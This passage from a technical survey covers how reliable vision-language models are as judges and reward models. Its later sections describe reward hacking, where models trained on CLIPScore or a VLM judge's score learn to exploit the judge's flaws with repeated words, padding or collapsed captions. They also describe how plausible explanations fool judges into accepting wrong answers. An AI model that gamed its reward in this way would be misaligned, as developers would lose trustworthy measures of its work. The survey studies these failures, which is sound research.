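The judges missed more than half of the wrong answers even without an explanation. The questions were hard, and the judges averaged only 52.1% when answering them themselves. GPT-5.4 mini, also one of the judges, rejected only 17.7% of its own wrong answers. With a reasoning trace, the judges accepted over 70% of the wrong answers on average. Even when judges had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect", a plausible explanation led them to accept it 36% to 39% of the time.

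### Discriminability and decision criterion

Explanations made the judges worse at rejecting wrong answers but better at accepting correct ones. Signal detection theory separates two changes that could lie behind such results. Discriminability, written d′, measures how well a judge tells correct answers from wrong ones. The decision criterion, c, measures how much it takes for the judge to accept an answer. Cai and colleagues compute them as

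d′ = z(W) − z(R)

c = ½ [z(W) + z(R)]

where W is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects and R is the share of correct answers that it rejects. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. It is 0 for 50%, about −1 for 16% and about 1 for 84%. A judge that guesses has a d′ of 0, and a lower c means that it accepts answers more readily.

The averages for the answer alone and with a reasoning trace give the following results.

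| | Answer alone | With reasoning trace |
|---|---|---|
| z(W) | z(0.424) = −0.19 | z(0.286) = −0.57 |
| z(R) | z(0.233) = −0.73 | z(0.117) = −1.19 |
| d′ | −0.19 + 0.73 = 0.54 | −0.57 + 1.19 = 0.62 |
| c | ½ (−0.19 − 0.73) = −0.46 | ½ (−0.57 − 1.19) = −0.88 |

Cai and colleagues computed both measures for each judge before averaging. The criterion (c) shifted far toward acceptance, by −0.45, while discriminability (d′) rose by only 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.10 to +0.31), so the explanations may have helped the judges slightly or not at all. Discriminability was already low. On an even mix of correct and wrong answers, a judge with a d′ of 0.54 and a neutral criterion would be right only about 61% of the time.

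Overall accuracy hardly registered the change because the two effects nearly canceled out. With the answer alone, it was

(96 × 0.424 + 84 × 0.767) / 180 = 58.4%

and with a reasoning trace it was

(96 × 0.286 + 84 × 0.883) / 180 = 56.5%

The judges rejected about 13 fewer wrong answers and accepted about 10 more correct ones, so their number of correct verdicts fell by less than four out of 180.

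The same change could look like an improvement with a different mix of answers. If 90% of the answers were correct, as they might be for a strong model on easy questions, adding the reasoning trace would raise accuracy from 73% to 82%, even though 71 of every 100 wrong answers would pass instead of 58. Anyone who wants to catch ungrounded responses therefore needs separate rejection rates for correct and wrong answers.

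JUPE labels only the final answer, so a response with a correct answer counts as correct even if its explanation misdescribes the image. The judges accept more of these responses, but that doesn't necessarily mean they judge groundedness better.

### What the explanation has to contain

Two control conditions show that extra text alone doesn't have this effect. A generic explanation, which mentioned "key visual elements" and "spatial arrangement" but nothing specific to the question, shifted the criterion slightly toward rejection, by 0.08. An explanation taken from a different question on the same kind of material made all 14 judges stricter, by 0.95 on average. They rejected 74.5% of wrong answers but also 54.0% of correct ones. Discriminability stayed about the same in both conditions, so the judges were reacting to whether the explanation supported the answer and got little better at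 checking the answer or the explanation against the image.

This fits with informativeness bias, since an explanation adds information to a response. But generic text of the same general form didn't make the judges more lenient, so the kind of information matters.

Cai and colleagues replaced the images with blank ones for 11 judges. Discriminability, the ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones, fell in 40 of 44 combinations of judge and explanation condition, so the judges were still using the image. The explanation made the judges more willing to accept both correct and wrong answers.

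Lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain the effect. On a separate set of easy questions, the judges averaged 93.2% accuracy when they answered the questions themselves but rejected only 83.7% of deliberately wrong answers. These figures measure the gap that Zou and colleagues illustrated with examples. Explanations written to persuade lowered the rejection rate further, to about 77%, but on the main set they had roughly the same effect as plain justifications.

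### Judges that resisted

Two of the 14 judges did not become more lenient on the main set when an explanation was added. One of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rejected 61.5% of wrong answers when they were shown alone, 67.7% with a plain justification and 63.5% with a reasoning trace. Its criterion shifted slightly toward rejection, by about the same amount for supporting and generic explanations, so the content of the explanation seemed to matter little.

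GPT-5.6 Luna went from 28.1% to 38.5% and 34.4%, for a different reason. Its discriminability rose by 0.50 with a plain justification and 0.22 with a reasoning trace. But it also rose by 0.29 with the generic text, so the arguments may not have caused the improvement. On a second dataset, about objects in everyday scenes, explanations did make Luna more lenient.

The effect was largest in open models, whose rejection of wrong answers fell by about 20 points on average. For the other four proprietary judges, it fell by 4 to 13 points. Cai and colleagues ran the proprietary judges at the lowest reasoning setting available, so these figures may not hold at higher settings. When they separately asked judges to reason before giving a verdict, explanations still raised the ratings of wrong answers.

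The format of a response can make the problem worse. When the researchers merged the answer and its explanation into one open-ended response, which is how chatbots usually write, ratings for wrong answers rose by 0.20 to 0.23 on a 0-to-1 scale, compared with about 0.14 in the main test.

Pointing to the relevant part of the image didn't help either. On the second dataset, 12 judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers when shown the answers alone and 57.5% when shown a plain justification too. Adding a red box around the object named in the answer reduced the rate to 50.3%. The judges seem to have treated the box as further support for the answer, although it only showed where the object was.

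### Cautionary prompts

Cai and colleagues tested the effect of adding one sentence to the judging prompt when ten judges saw explanations written to persuade. Telling the judge to be conservative in accepting the answer worked best, increasing the rejection rate for wrong answers by 25% relative to the rate with explanations alone. Telling it to work out its own answer first increased the rate by 13%. If these ten judges started near the 30% average for all 14, the better prompt would bring them to about 37%, still below the 42% they would reject without any explanation. Warning the judge that the explanation might bias or persuade it had a smaller effect, as did asking it to summarize the explanation first.

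The results also varied widely between judges. The instruction to be conservative raised Gemma 3 12B's rejection of wrong answers by 22.7 points, more than making up for the effect of the explanations, but lowered InternVL3.5-8B's by 1.0 point. A prompt that works for one judge therefore needs to be retested on any other. Where only the final answer matters, it is simpler to leave the explanation out of the judge's prompt.

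## Trials of ways to improve the judge

Cautionary prompts helped only some judges, so researchers have also tried larger changes. Some have the judge correct the responses or check their claims separately before giving a verdict. Others train a model specifically for judging.

### Correcting responses before comparing them

Zou and colleagues developed BIRCH to reduce informativeness bias, the preference for the more detailed answer. Before comparing two responses, such as the correct one about the dog and the one that adds a cat, the judge writes a third text, the anchor, which should be as detailed as the responses but free of their errors.

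1. The judge corrects each response against the photo. It leaves "The dog is lying on a red sofa" alone, and in the other response it replaces the cat with a note that no cat is visible.
2. It merges the corrected versions into the anchor: "A brown dog is lying on a red sofa, its body resting on the seat cushions. No cat is visible."
3. It compares both responses with the anchor and picks the better one.

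The anchor explicitly contradicts the claim about the cat, so the judge no longer has to spot that error while also weighing depth and helpfulness. The anchor also mentions the dog's color and the cushions, so the richer response still gets credit for those true details.

The researchers compared BIRCH with two simpler aids that the judge writes without using the responses: its own answer to the question and a caption of the image. If the judge's answer is "The dog is lying on a red sofa", it may mark down a response for calling the dog brown because its answer leaves out the dog's color. A caption is unlikely to mention that there is no cat, so the judge may still accept a response that describes one. The table shows how often four of the judges picked the response people preferred on MLLM-as-a-Judge.

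| Judge | No aid | Image caption | Own answer | BIRCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5% | 65.8% | 65.1% | 75.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.6% | 68.0% | 69.2% | 73.4% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 65.3% | 66.7% | 63.2% | 75.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 56.2% | 54.7% | 53.3% | 59.5% |

On VL-RewardBench, BIRCH raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.1% to 67.0%, while both simpler aids lowered it slightly. Across eight judges and both benchmarks, BIRCH added 2.6 to 9.8 points. It needs one extra call to the model, which raised the time per comparison from 3.9 to 7.5 seconds on LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, the judge the researchers timed.

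About two thirds of GPT-4o's gain on MLLM-as-a-Judge came from pairs where the plainer response was better. Its accuracy on those pairs rose from 26.3% to 45.3%, which is still below chance. If the two kinds of pair were equally common, its overall accuracy would rise from 55.8% to 67.7%. Using its own answer as a reference also raised accuracy by 5.5 points on pairs where the plainer response was better, but lowered it by 4.6 points on the other pairs, which are more common.

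The remaining failures can start in the anchor or in the final comparison. In one example, a response gave a figure as "5.2 million" instead of 5,200 million, and the anchor repeated the error. In another, the anchor was correct, but the judge still chose the more detailed response, which didn't answer the question of what a balloon was filled with. Weaker judges also gained less, probably because they are worse at correcting responses. When GPT-5 scored texts for correctness, anchors by Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 4.4 and those by LLaVA-1.5-13B averaged 3.7, compared with 3.1 and 3.2 for the original responses.

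The hand-corrected labels may slightly favor BIRCH. In several published examples, annotators had chosen a response with a false detail, and the researchers reversed the choice. Those corrections look right, but they make the benchmark reward checking details more than the original labels did.

### Checking one claim at a time

BIRCH still gives a single verdict. Claim-by-claim checking instead splits a response into small statements and checks each one against the image, so a user can see which statement failed. The 2023 metric FaithScore applied this method to VLM responses. A language model picks out the parts of a response that describe the image and splits them into atomic facts, which each state one thing. A vision-language model then checks every fact, and the score is the share that the image supports.

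The added-cat response might yield eight claims: there is a dog, the dog is brown, it is lying on a sofa, the sofa is red, its body is resting on the seat cushions, there is a cat, the cat is grey, and the cat is sitting beside the dog. The first five are true, so the score is 5/8, or 0.63. If the language model puts the cat in one claim, "A grey cat is sitting beside the dog", the score rises to 5/6, or 0.83, although the response is the same. If it misses the cat, the score is 1, and even a perfect checker can't correct the mistake.

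Requiring every claim to pass makes the verdict less sensitive to how finely the response is split, but it lets the checker's errors accumulate. Suppose the checker correctly passes 95% of true claims and its errors are independent. A grounded response with eight claims would then pass 66% of the time (0.95⁸) and one with 20 claims only 36% of the time, so longer grounded responses would fail more often than shorter ones.

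Splitting can also lose context. "It is sitting beside the dog" is impossible to check if the splitter has dropped the sentence that explains what "it" is. The method also doesn't measure instruction adherence, since "The dog is brown and the sofa is red" gets full marks for its two true claims even if it ignores the instruction.

VQAScore, from 2024, also uses a question but doesn't split the text. The score is the probability that a vision-language model answers "yes" when asked whether the image shows the whole text. It was built to evaluate image generators, where the text is the user's prompt.

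### Separate questions and negation

*NEGT2IBENCH* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) compared CLIP-type scores, single questions about a whole prompt, and separate questions about its parts. It used 600 generated images whose prompts contained up to two positive and two negated statements, such as "a non-wooden bench". Three people per image answered a yes-or-no question about each object and statement, and an image passed if the majority answer to every question was right. The table shows Cohen's kappa between each judge and these labels.

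| Judge | One question for the whole prompt | Separate questions | Separate questions, negated wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| VQAScore | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

Asking the judge separate questions helped far more than using a larger model. For comparison, a single annotator had a kappa of 0.66 with the majority of the other two. That majority is noisier than the majority of all three, so a judge that scores above 0.66 against the full panel isn't necessarily more reliable than a person.

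CLIP-type scores have no natural pass mark, so the researchers compared rankings instead. CLIPScore had a Kendall's tau of 0.13 with the share of elements that people marked correct, while asking Qwen3-VL-32B separate questions gave 0.63. CLIPScore's tau was 0.39 on prompts with one positive statement but −0.01 on prompts with one negated statement. NegationCLIP, an encoder trained on negated captions, had a tau of only 0.17 overall.

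The last column of the table shows how often each model gave opposite answers to a question and its negation, such as "Is the bench wooden?" and "Is the bench non-wooden?" Both questions ask about the same fact, so the answers should be opposite. Qwen3-VL-32B gave opposite answers for 77.5% of negated statements, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B for only 40.7%. A checker should therefore turn "There is no cat in the picture" into "Is there a cat in the picture?" and count "no" as confirming the statement.

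The test probably overstates how well separate questions work. The questions came from the templates used to write the prompts, so the results don't include errors from splitting a prompt into questions. The human labels came from the same questions. The prompts were also much shorter than a typical chatbot response.

In the published counts behind the kappa of 0.74, Qwen3-VL-32B passed 32 of the 394 images that people rejected (8%) and rejected 37 of the 206 that people accepted (18%).

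This judge took about 0.2 seconds per question, or one second for the average image, which had 4.7 questions. At that rate, checking a description with 40 claims would take more than eight seconds. Elfatairy and colleagues also built a checker from small, specialized vision models that detect objects, outline them and estimate depth. It reached a kappa of 0.72 with 1.24 billion parameters, compared with Qwen3-VL's 32 billion. But it covers only 79 kinds of object and six categories of statement, so it can't check free-form responses.

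### Questions drawn from the image

Checking the claims in a response can't reveal what the response leaves out, so *CapProbe* takes its questions from the image instead. It divided 346 images into regions and used language models to write multiple-choice questions about each region. Three annotators then spent over 200 hours reviewing the questions, which left 25,650, or about 74 per image. To score a caption, *CapProbe* has a language model answer the questions from the caption alone, with the option to answer that the caption doesn't include the information.

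Two things determine the overall accuracy:

overall accuracy = share of questions answered × accuracy on those questions

The score is the share of questions answered multiplied by the accuracy on those questions. It is 68.7% for captions by Gemini 3.1 Pro (73.7% × 93.3%) and 34.4% for captions by GPT-4o (36.4% × 94.5%). All 13 captioning models had between 92% and 95% accuracy on the questions answered, so the ranking depends almost entirely on how much the captions cover. Gemini 3.1 Pro's captions were also more than three times as long as GPT-4o's.

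Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of groundedness. Applied to the dog photo, this method would catch the blue sofa, because a question about the sofa's color would get the wrong answer. It could easily miss the cat, which isn't in the photo, because questions about regions of the image cover only what is there. Claim-by-claim checking can catch the cat but misses things in the image that the caption leaves out, so a full evaluation of a long caption needs both methods.

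The score also depends on which model reads the caption. Captions by Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 68.7% when Qwen3-32B read them, 43.3% with Qwen3-8B and 78.2% with Llama 3.1 8B. The designers attribute this mainly to how readily each model responds that the caption doesn't give the answer. The top three captioning models ranked in the same order with all three readers, so the scores are more useful for comparing captioning models than as absolute grades. Even the comparison may favor Gemini 3.1 Pro, which helped write the questions.

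### Training a judge to verify claims

Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026), in *MJ1*, built claim checking into a judge's reasoning and then trained the judge. Their judge, MJ1, works through five stages:

1. It describes what the images show.
2. It lists the claims in each response.
3. It marks each claim as consistent or inconsistent with its description.
4. It compares the responses on criteria for the task.
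5. It gives each a score from 1 to 10, with no ties.

The judge describes the image first because models tend to attend less to the image as they write more text. For the added-cat response, the judge would write that the photo shows only a dog before checking the claim about the cat.

The researchers first tested these instructions without any training, on 500 items from each of two parts of Multimodal RewardBench 2. Accuracy rose from 62.4% to 66.2% on image editing and from 53.4% to 55.1% on reasoning about images. The gain on reasoning is about nine more correct verdicts out of 500, which could be chance. In the MLLM-as-a-Judge study, adding reasoning steps about the image reduced agreement with people, so the benefit seems to depend on the model and the exact steps.

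Training began with examples of good reasoning and continued with reinforcement learning, in which the judge writes 32 judgments for each pair and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The reward is

R = format (0 to 0.2) + correctness (0 or 1) + consistency (0 or 1)

To measure consistency, a program swaps the two responses along with the judge's notes about them, and deletes the evaluation and scores. The judge then writes those parts again, and it earns the point if it still prefers the same response. Without this reward, the model picked the response labeled A about twice as often as B, although A and B were the better response equally often. The reward nearly eliminated this imbalance.

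| Part of Multimodal RewardBench 2 | Before training | MJ1 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating images | 60.0% | 80.2% | 74.4% |
| Editing images | 59.5% | 78.1% | 74.9% |
| Mixed text and images | 57.3% | 73.5% | 76.4% |
| Reasoning about images | 57.3% | 76.4% | 79.5% |
| Average | 58.5% | 77.0% | 76.3% |

This is a large improvement for a model that uses only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time, but it combines the effects of 70,000 training pairs, the five stages and the consistency reward. MJ1 also did worse than Gemini 3 Pro on reasoning about images, the part closest to judging written answers.

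The consistency reward mainly addresses position bias. The judge keeps its description of the images when the responses swap places, so if that description wrongly includes a cat, the judge can prefer the response that adds a cat both times and still earn the reward. Only the correctness reward penalizes that mistake. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a judge could in principle earn the consistency reward with a coherent description that ignores the image. They have some evidence that consistency is related to what the image shows. Before training, the model was most consistent when given the right image, less so with a blank one and least with an image from another item.

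### Reward models that output a number

A reward model can skip the written reasoning. Its developers take a VLM, replace the part that predicts the next word with a small network that outputs one number, and train it on pairs in which one response is better. The usual loss is

L = −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻)

where r⁺ is the score of the better response, r⁻ is the score of the worse one, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). If the correct response about the dog scores 2 and the added-cat response scores 1, σ(1) is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are the other way round, the loss is 1.31. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing. The scores rank responses, but no particular value means "grounded".

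*Skywork-VL Reward* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained such a model on about 190,000 pairs, 70% of them with images. *BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used 2.8 million pairs from seven datasets, some of them text-only. *Learning What Matters* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained a variant named VL-MDR. It scores a response on 21 dimensions, such as object location or counting, and combines the three most relevant to the request, so a low score can be traced to a particular dimension. All three models started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The table shows their accuracy on VL-RewardBench.

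| Model | Hallucination | Reasoning | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before training | 42.0% | 63.0% | 48.0% |
| Skywork-VL Reward | 80.0% | 61.0% | 73.1% |
| VL-MDR | 75.2% | 69.1% | 73.1% |
| BaseReward | 92.2% | 81.8% | 82.2% |

On hallucinations, all three scored above GPT-4o's 67.6%, but Skywork-VL Reward got slightly worse at reasoning after training. The untrained model's score on hallucinations is also uncertain, since Wang and colleagues measured 42.0% and the VL-MDR paper gives 21.8% for the same part of the benchmark. Many of the benchmark's pairs were chosen because they fooled other small VLMs, so some of the gain may come from unlearning a bias shared with those models.

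Reward models run quickly because they don't generate text. On one graphics card, Skywork-VL Reward took 0.22 hours to judge all of VL-RewardBench, or about 0.6 seconds per pair. Three judges of similar size that generate text took 0.40 to 0.52 hours.

### Whether the gains carry over

A judge can be accurate on one set of hallucinations and still judge other responses poorly. Before building BaseReward, Zhang and colleagues trained a separate model on each of several datasets and tested each model on several benchmarks. The datasets included RLAIF-V and MMPR, which contain responses about images, and Olmo-2 and Tulu-3, which contain only text.

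| Training data | VL-RewardBench, hallucination | Multimodal RewardBench, all | Same, visual questions | Same, preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 92.4% | 65.3% | 79.5% | 49.2% |
| MMPR | 95.5% | 69.8% | 84.0% | 49.8% |
| Olmo-2 | 57.6% | 71.4% | 85.6% | 61.5% |
| Tulu-3 | 60.4% | 70.1% | 83.0% | 61.3% |

The model trained on RLAIF-V alone reached 92.4% on hallucinations but did no better than guessing on the preference part of the other benchmark. That part covers more than groundedness, so the failure isn't surprising. The model's result on visual questions is more informative, because the right answer usually depends on the image, and it did worse than both models trained only on text. A likely explanation is that the hallucination pairs in VL-RewardBench resemble those in RLAIF-V, so training on RLAIF-V teaches a model to recognize that kind of pair. The training data for Skywork-VL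 Reward, VL-MDR, BaseReward and MJ1 all include RLAIF-V.

Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern. Skywork-VL Reward scored 12 points higher than GPT-4o on the hallucination part of VL-RewardBench, but five points lower on Multimodal RewardBench (65.7% against 70.8%). VL-MDR was less accurate than Skywork-VL Reward on hallucinations but scored higher on Multimodal RewardBench, at 69.0%. On a third benchmark, MM-RLHF-Reward Bench, VL-MDR scored 85.3% and Skywork-VL Reward 70.6%.

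Trained judges may also inherit the blind spots of the models that labeled their data. For VL-MDR, three large VLMs checked 414,000 pairs, and the researchers kept the 78% on which all three agreed with the original label. This filter removes many wrong labels, but it probably also removes correct labels on pairs that VLMs often misjudge.

### Validating a judge on labeled responses

Because these gains vary so much with the data, users should test a judge on responses like the ones it will check. In an invented example, people label 100 such responses, and a judge then accepts or rejects each one.

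| Human label | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not grounded | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Grounded | 54 | 6 | 60 |

The judge agrees with people on 84 of the 100 responses. The two error rates are more informative:

- wrong responses accepted: 10 / 40 = 25%
- right responses rejected: 6 / 60 = 10%

Both are estimates from small samples. A common way to calculate a 95% range for a share p of n items is the Wilson interval:

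[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96. For the wrong responses, p is 0.25 and n is 40, so the range is 14% to 40%. For the right ones, p is 0.10 and n is 60, and the range is 5% to 20%. The sample can't show whether the judge lets through one ungrounded response in seven or two in five. If all 100 responses had been ungrounded and the judge had accepted 25, the range would still be 18% to 34%. Halving its width takes about four times as many items.

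The effect of these error rates depends on how common ungrounded responses are. If they make up 10% of everyday responses instead of 40%, then out of 1,000 responses the judge accepts 25 of the 100 ungrounded ones and 810 of the 900 grounded ones, so only 3% of the responses it accepts are ungrounded. But it rejects 75 ungrounded responses and 90 grounded ones, so more than half of its rejections are mistakes.

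The same sample can test a remedy if both versions of the judge are run on the same responses. Suppose the new version accepts 6 of the 40 ungrounded responses instead of 10, and no other verdict on those 40 changes. If the remedy made no difference, each of the four changed verdicts would be equally likely to go either way, and the probability of all four going the same way would be 2 × 0.5⁴, or 12.5%. In a sample of this size, a fall in the share of ungrounded responses accepted from 25% to 15% could therefore easily be luck.

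The sample of 100 responses should contain the model's real errors, because planted errors are easier to detect. Any cutoff for a reward model or CLIPScore should come from a separate labeled sample, since choosing it on the same 100 responses would make the error rates look lower than they are.

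## Choosing or training responses by a judge's score

A judge's error rates on ordinary responses are a poor guide to how well its scores work for picking responses or training a model. Both uses favor the highest-scoring responses, including those the judge overrates, so a judge that agrees well with people on a random sample can still make poor choices.

Suppose a model describes the dog photo many times (all figures are invented). Of its responses, 60% are grounded and the judge scores them 8 out of 10. Another 35% contain an error that the judge detects, and score 3. The last 5% add a vivid grey cat that isn't in the photo, and score 9. If we pick one grounded and one ungrounded response at random, the judge scores the grounded one higher in 35 of 40 cases, or 87.5%.

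A program generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. It keeps a cat response if it generates at least one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.95ᴺ. It keeps a grounded response if it generates no cat responses and at least one grounded one, which happens with probability 0.95ᴺ − 0.35ᴺ.

| Candidates | Keeps a grounded response | Keeps a cat response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 5% |
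| 2 | 78% | 10% |
| 4 | 80% | 19% |
| 8 | 66% | 34% |
| 16 | 44% | 56% |
| 64 | 4% | 96% |

Choosing among a few candidates helps, but with 16 the result is worse than picking a response at random.

Reinforcement learning repeatedly favors responses that the judge scores highly. The model writes several responses, and training makes each one more or less likely depending on how far its score is above or below the average. With an average of 6.3, the cat responses are 2.7 points above it, the grounded ones 1.7 above and the rest 3.3 below. At first the model improves, because the errors that the judge detects become rarer. Once those are gone, the average is between 8 and 9, which is above the grounded responses' score of 8, so training starts to make them less likely. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model's score rises because it exploits flaws in the reward instead of doing better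 work.

### Picking the best of several answers

The best evidence for choosing responses by a judge's score comes from VL-RewardBench. Li and colleagues had two open models write eight answers to each question in MMMU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions about images with known answers. Six VLM judges then each picked the answer they judged best. Judges that were more accurate on VL-RewardBench produced larger accuracy gains on MMMU-Pro, with a Pearson correlation of 0.946 for one answering model and 0.914 for the other. With GPT-4o as the judge, the accuracy of LLaVA-OneVision-7B rose from 35.7% to 52.5%.

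Both correlations are imprecise because they are based on only six judges. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.58 to 0.99 for the first and 0.40 to 0.99 for the second. The second doesn't independently confirm the first, because both come from the same judges. The two tests also overlap, since some of VL-RewardBench's reasoning pairs come from MMMU-Pro.

The result is also weak evidence about open-ended responses. A judge that can solve an exam question can pick the answer that matches its own, but a description of a photo has no single right answer. Even the best judge did hardly better than guessing on VL-RewardBench's general requests.

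Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, tested selection on open-ended questions and got mixed results. They used three datasets of response pairs to train reward models that output a number, then used each model to pick the best of 64 responses. GPT-4o graded the chosen responses on MM-Vet (a range of visual skills), LLaVA-Bench (helpfulness) and MMHal-V (hallucination, with higher scores for more faithful responses).

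| Reward model's training data | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 43.4 | 73.3 | 3.26 |
| VLFeedback | 49.0 | 80.5 | 3.70 |
| POVID | 46.7 | 69.6 | 3.43 |
| RLHF-V | 39.9 | 73.1 | 3.55 |

Selection improved the hallucination score every time, but selecting with two of the three reward models lowered the score on a more general benchmark. Because GPT-4o graded the responses, the table can't show errors that both GPT-4o and the reward models miss.

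The researchers trace the failures to shortcuts in the text. The reward models were right 91.4% of the time on new pairs from the dataset they were trained on, but only 68.1% on pairs from the other two. Removing the images from both training and testing lowered the first figure by only 1.2 points. POVID's creators, for example, made the worse response by adding hallucinations to a good answer, which often brought in details the question hadn't asked for. A model can learn to reject such details without the image, and a text-only model was right 99.5% of the time on POVID. Rejecting extra details is roughly the reverse of informativeness bias, but it is just as unrelated to what the image shows.

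Their remedy trains a text-only copy of the reward model alongside the main one and gives each pair the weight

w = L(text only) / [L(text only) + L(with image)]

where L is the loss on that pair. If the text-only copy has a loss of 0.1 and the main model 0.3, the pair gets a weight of 0.25. If the losses are 1.5 and 0.5, the weight is 0.75. Training therefore concentrates on pairs where the text is misleading. Accuracy on unfamiliar data rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on familiar data fell by about one point. All nine best-of-64 results improved, and the RLHF-V model's MM-Vet score rose from 39.9 to 44.5, slightly above the score without selection.

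### Captioning models trained on CLIP scores

Training a captioning model on CLIPScore alone produces badly written captions. *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (2022) compared several rewards for the same captioning model. CIDEr uses word overlap to measure how closely the captions resemble human ones.

| Reward | CLIPScore | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | 0.759 | 124.9 |
| CLIPScore | 0.860 | 11.2 |
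| CLIPScore and a grammar score | 0.793 | 71.0 |
| CLIPScore and CIDEr | 0.772 | 124.6 |

The model trained on CLIPScore alone had by far the highest CLIPScore, but one of its captions, for an airport photo, ended "outside a terminal window motion position area motionn". When a program searched for photos by caption, it ranked the right photo first for 42.5% of the model's captions, compared with 29.5% of human ones. The search also used CLIP, so it could reward the same broken sentences.

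In *Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model*, Moratelli, Cornia and colleagues (2024) found that, with one image encoder, captions averaged 1.5 repeated words before reinforcement learning on CLIPScore and 11.8 after. Some repetition is normal, since words like "a" recur. They attribute the increase to CLIP's bag-of-words matching, in which repeating "dog" and "sofa" can raise the score more than including words like "is" and "on".

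They then retrained CLIP to reject the bad captions that earlier models had learned to write. Using this version as the reward reduced repetition to 2.7 words per caption. The retraining fixes the flaws in CLIP that let those captions score well, but training a new captioning model could still expose others.

Mixing in a reference-based score also helps. *L-CLIPScore* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2025) used a compressed version of CLIP as the reward. Training on the CLIP-type score alone raised that score to 82.3, from 76.3 for a model trained on CIDEr, but lowered CIDEr from 114.5 to 47.2, and the captions repeated words for the same object. Training on an equal mix of CIDEr and a CLIP-type score that also uses references gave 77.7 on the CLIP-type score and 118.7 on CIDEr, both higher than training on CIDEr alone. The exact proportions made little difference. CIDEr measures how closely captions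 resemble human ones, so its recovery doesn't show that the captions' claims are true.

People preferred captions from a model trained with a CLIP-type reward when the reward also covered grammar. In the 2022 study, raters compared captions for 50 photos. They chose captions from the model trained on CLIPScore and grammar 51.0% of the time and captions from the model trained on CIDEr 30.8% of the time. The rest were ties. The lead was smallest for relations between objects, where CLIP is weak. CLIP-guided decoding avoids the grammar problem by having a VLM write the sentences.

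### Training on a VLM judge's score

Judges that can process a full sentence have different flaws. In *CapRL*, Xing, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained a small captioning model on the scores of two small VLM judges. One judge, UnifiedReward, gave higher scores to short captions, probably because its own training data included many. The captions shrank until the model wrote only ":description". The other judge, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, gave higher scores to long captions, and the model learned to add passages unrelated to the image. *CapRL++* (2026), which extends the work to video, describes the same two problems.

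To measure caption quality, Xing and colleagues had a language model answer questions about each image from its caption alone. Average accuracy was 39.9% before training, 38.4% after training with the first judge and 42.5% after training with the second. So training with the second judge made the captions more informative overall, though it also encouraged padding. The small drop with the first judge is surprising if the captions had collapsed. Either the researchers tested the model before the captions had fully collapsed, or many of the questions can be answered without a useful caption.

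Their alternative reward is the share of multiple-choice questions that a language model answers correctly from the caption. It raised the average to 48.3%, level with a captioning model 24 times as large. The reward has an advantage on this test because the two are closely similar. As with *CapProbe*, it can't penalize a caption for inventing a cat unless a question is about the cat.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether checking the visual evidence makes a reward safer. They trained models on questions with images where the right response was sometimes to refuse. One reward was based on matching keywords from a reference answer, and another added points for naming things in the image, also checked by keyword. The second reward made hacking more common at all four model sizes, raising it from 25.5% to 27.7% of responses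 for the smallest model. A response can earn the extra points by mentioning an object without describing it correctly.

On chart questions, they used a VLM judge to check the visual evidence instead, and hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that only reliable checks help. That is plausible, but the two experiments also used different tasks, which could explain the difference. The same VLM checked the evidence during training and graded the final responses, so some of the improvement may come from learning to produce responses that this VLM scores highly.

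After training with the reference-answer reward in this study, the largest model's responses improved by an average of 0.22 points on a ten-point scale, but 26.4% of them were worse than before.

None of these studies had people count hallucinations before and after training on a VLM judge's score. Without such a count, a drop in measured hallucination could mean that the responses are better grounded or that their errors are harder for the judge to detect.

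### Robots trained on a judge's score

Robot tasks provide a cleaner test, because people can easily see whether a drawer is open. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 VLMs on scoring robots' progress in videos of attempted tasks, from 1 to 5. People had checked the correct scores for all 2,831 videos. The mean absolute error was 0.69 for GPT-5 mini, 0.81 for GPT-5, 0.85 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.91 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model built for robotics. Always answering 3 would give an error of 1.2 if all five scores were equally common.

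The researchers' own model, RoboReward 8B, had the lowest error, at 0.67. Most of the available videos showed successes, so they created failures by cutting videos short or pairing them with a different instruction. For example, they used a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot as a failed attempt to clean the pot. Training a smaller version without these failures raised its error from 0.85 to 1.45.

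In simulation, robots trained with more accurate reward models succeeded more often, with a correlation of 0.83 between accuracy and success. The researchers then trained a real robot arm on two tasks and tested it 20 times on each.

| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
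| A person | 75% | 90% |

With 20 trials per model, the 40-point gap on the monkey task is unlikely to be due to chance in the test trials, but repeating the training could give different results. GPT-5 mini had almost the same error as RoboReward 8B, but the researchers did not use GPT-5 mini to train a real robot.

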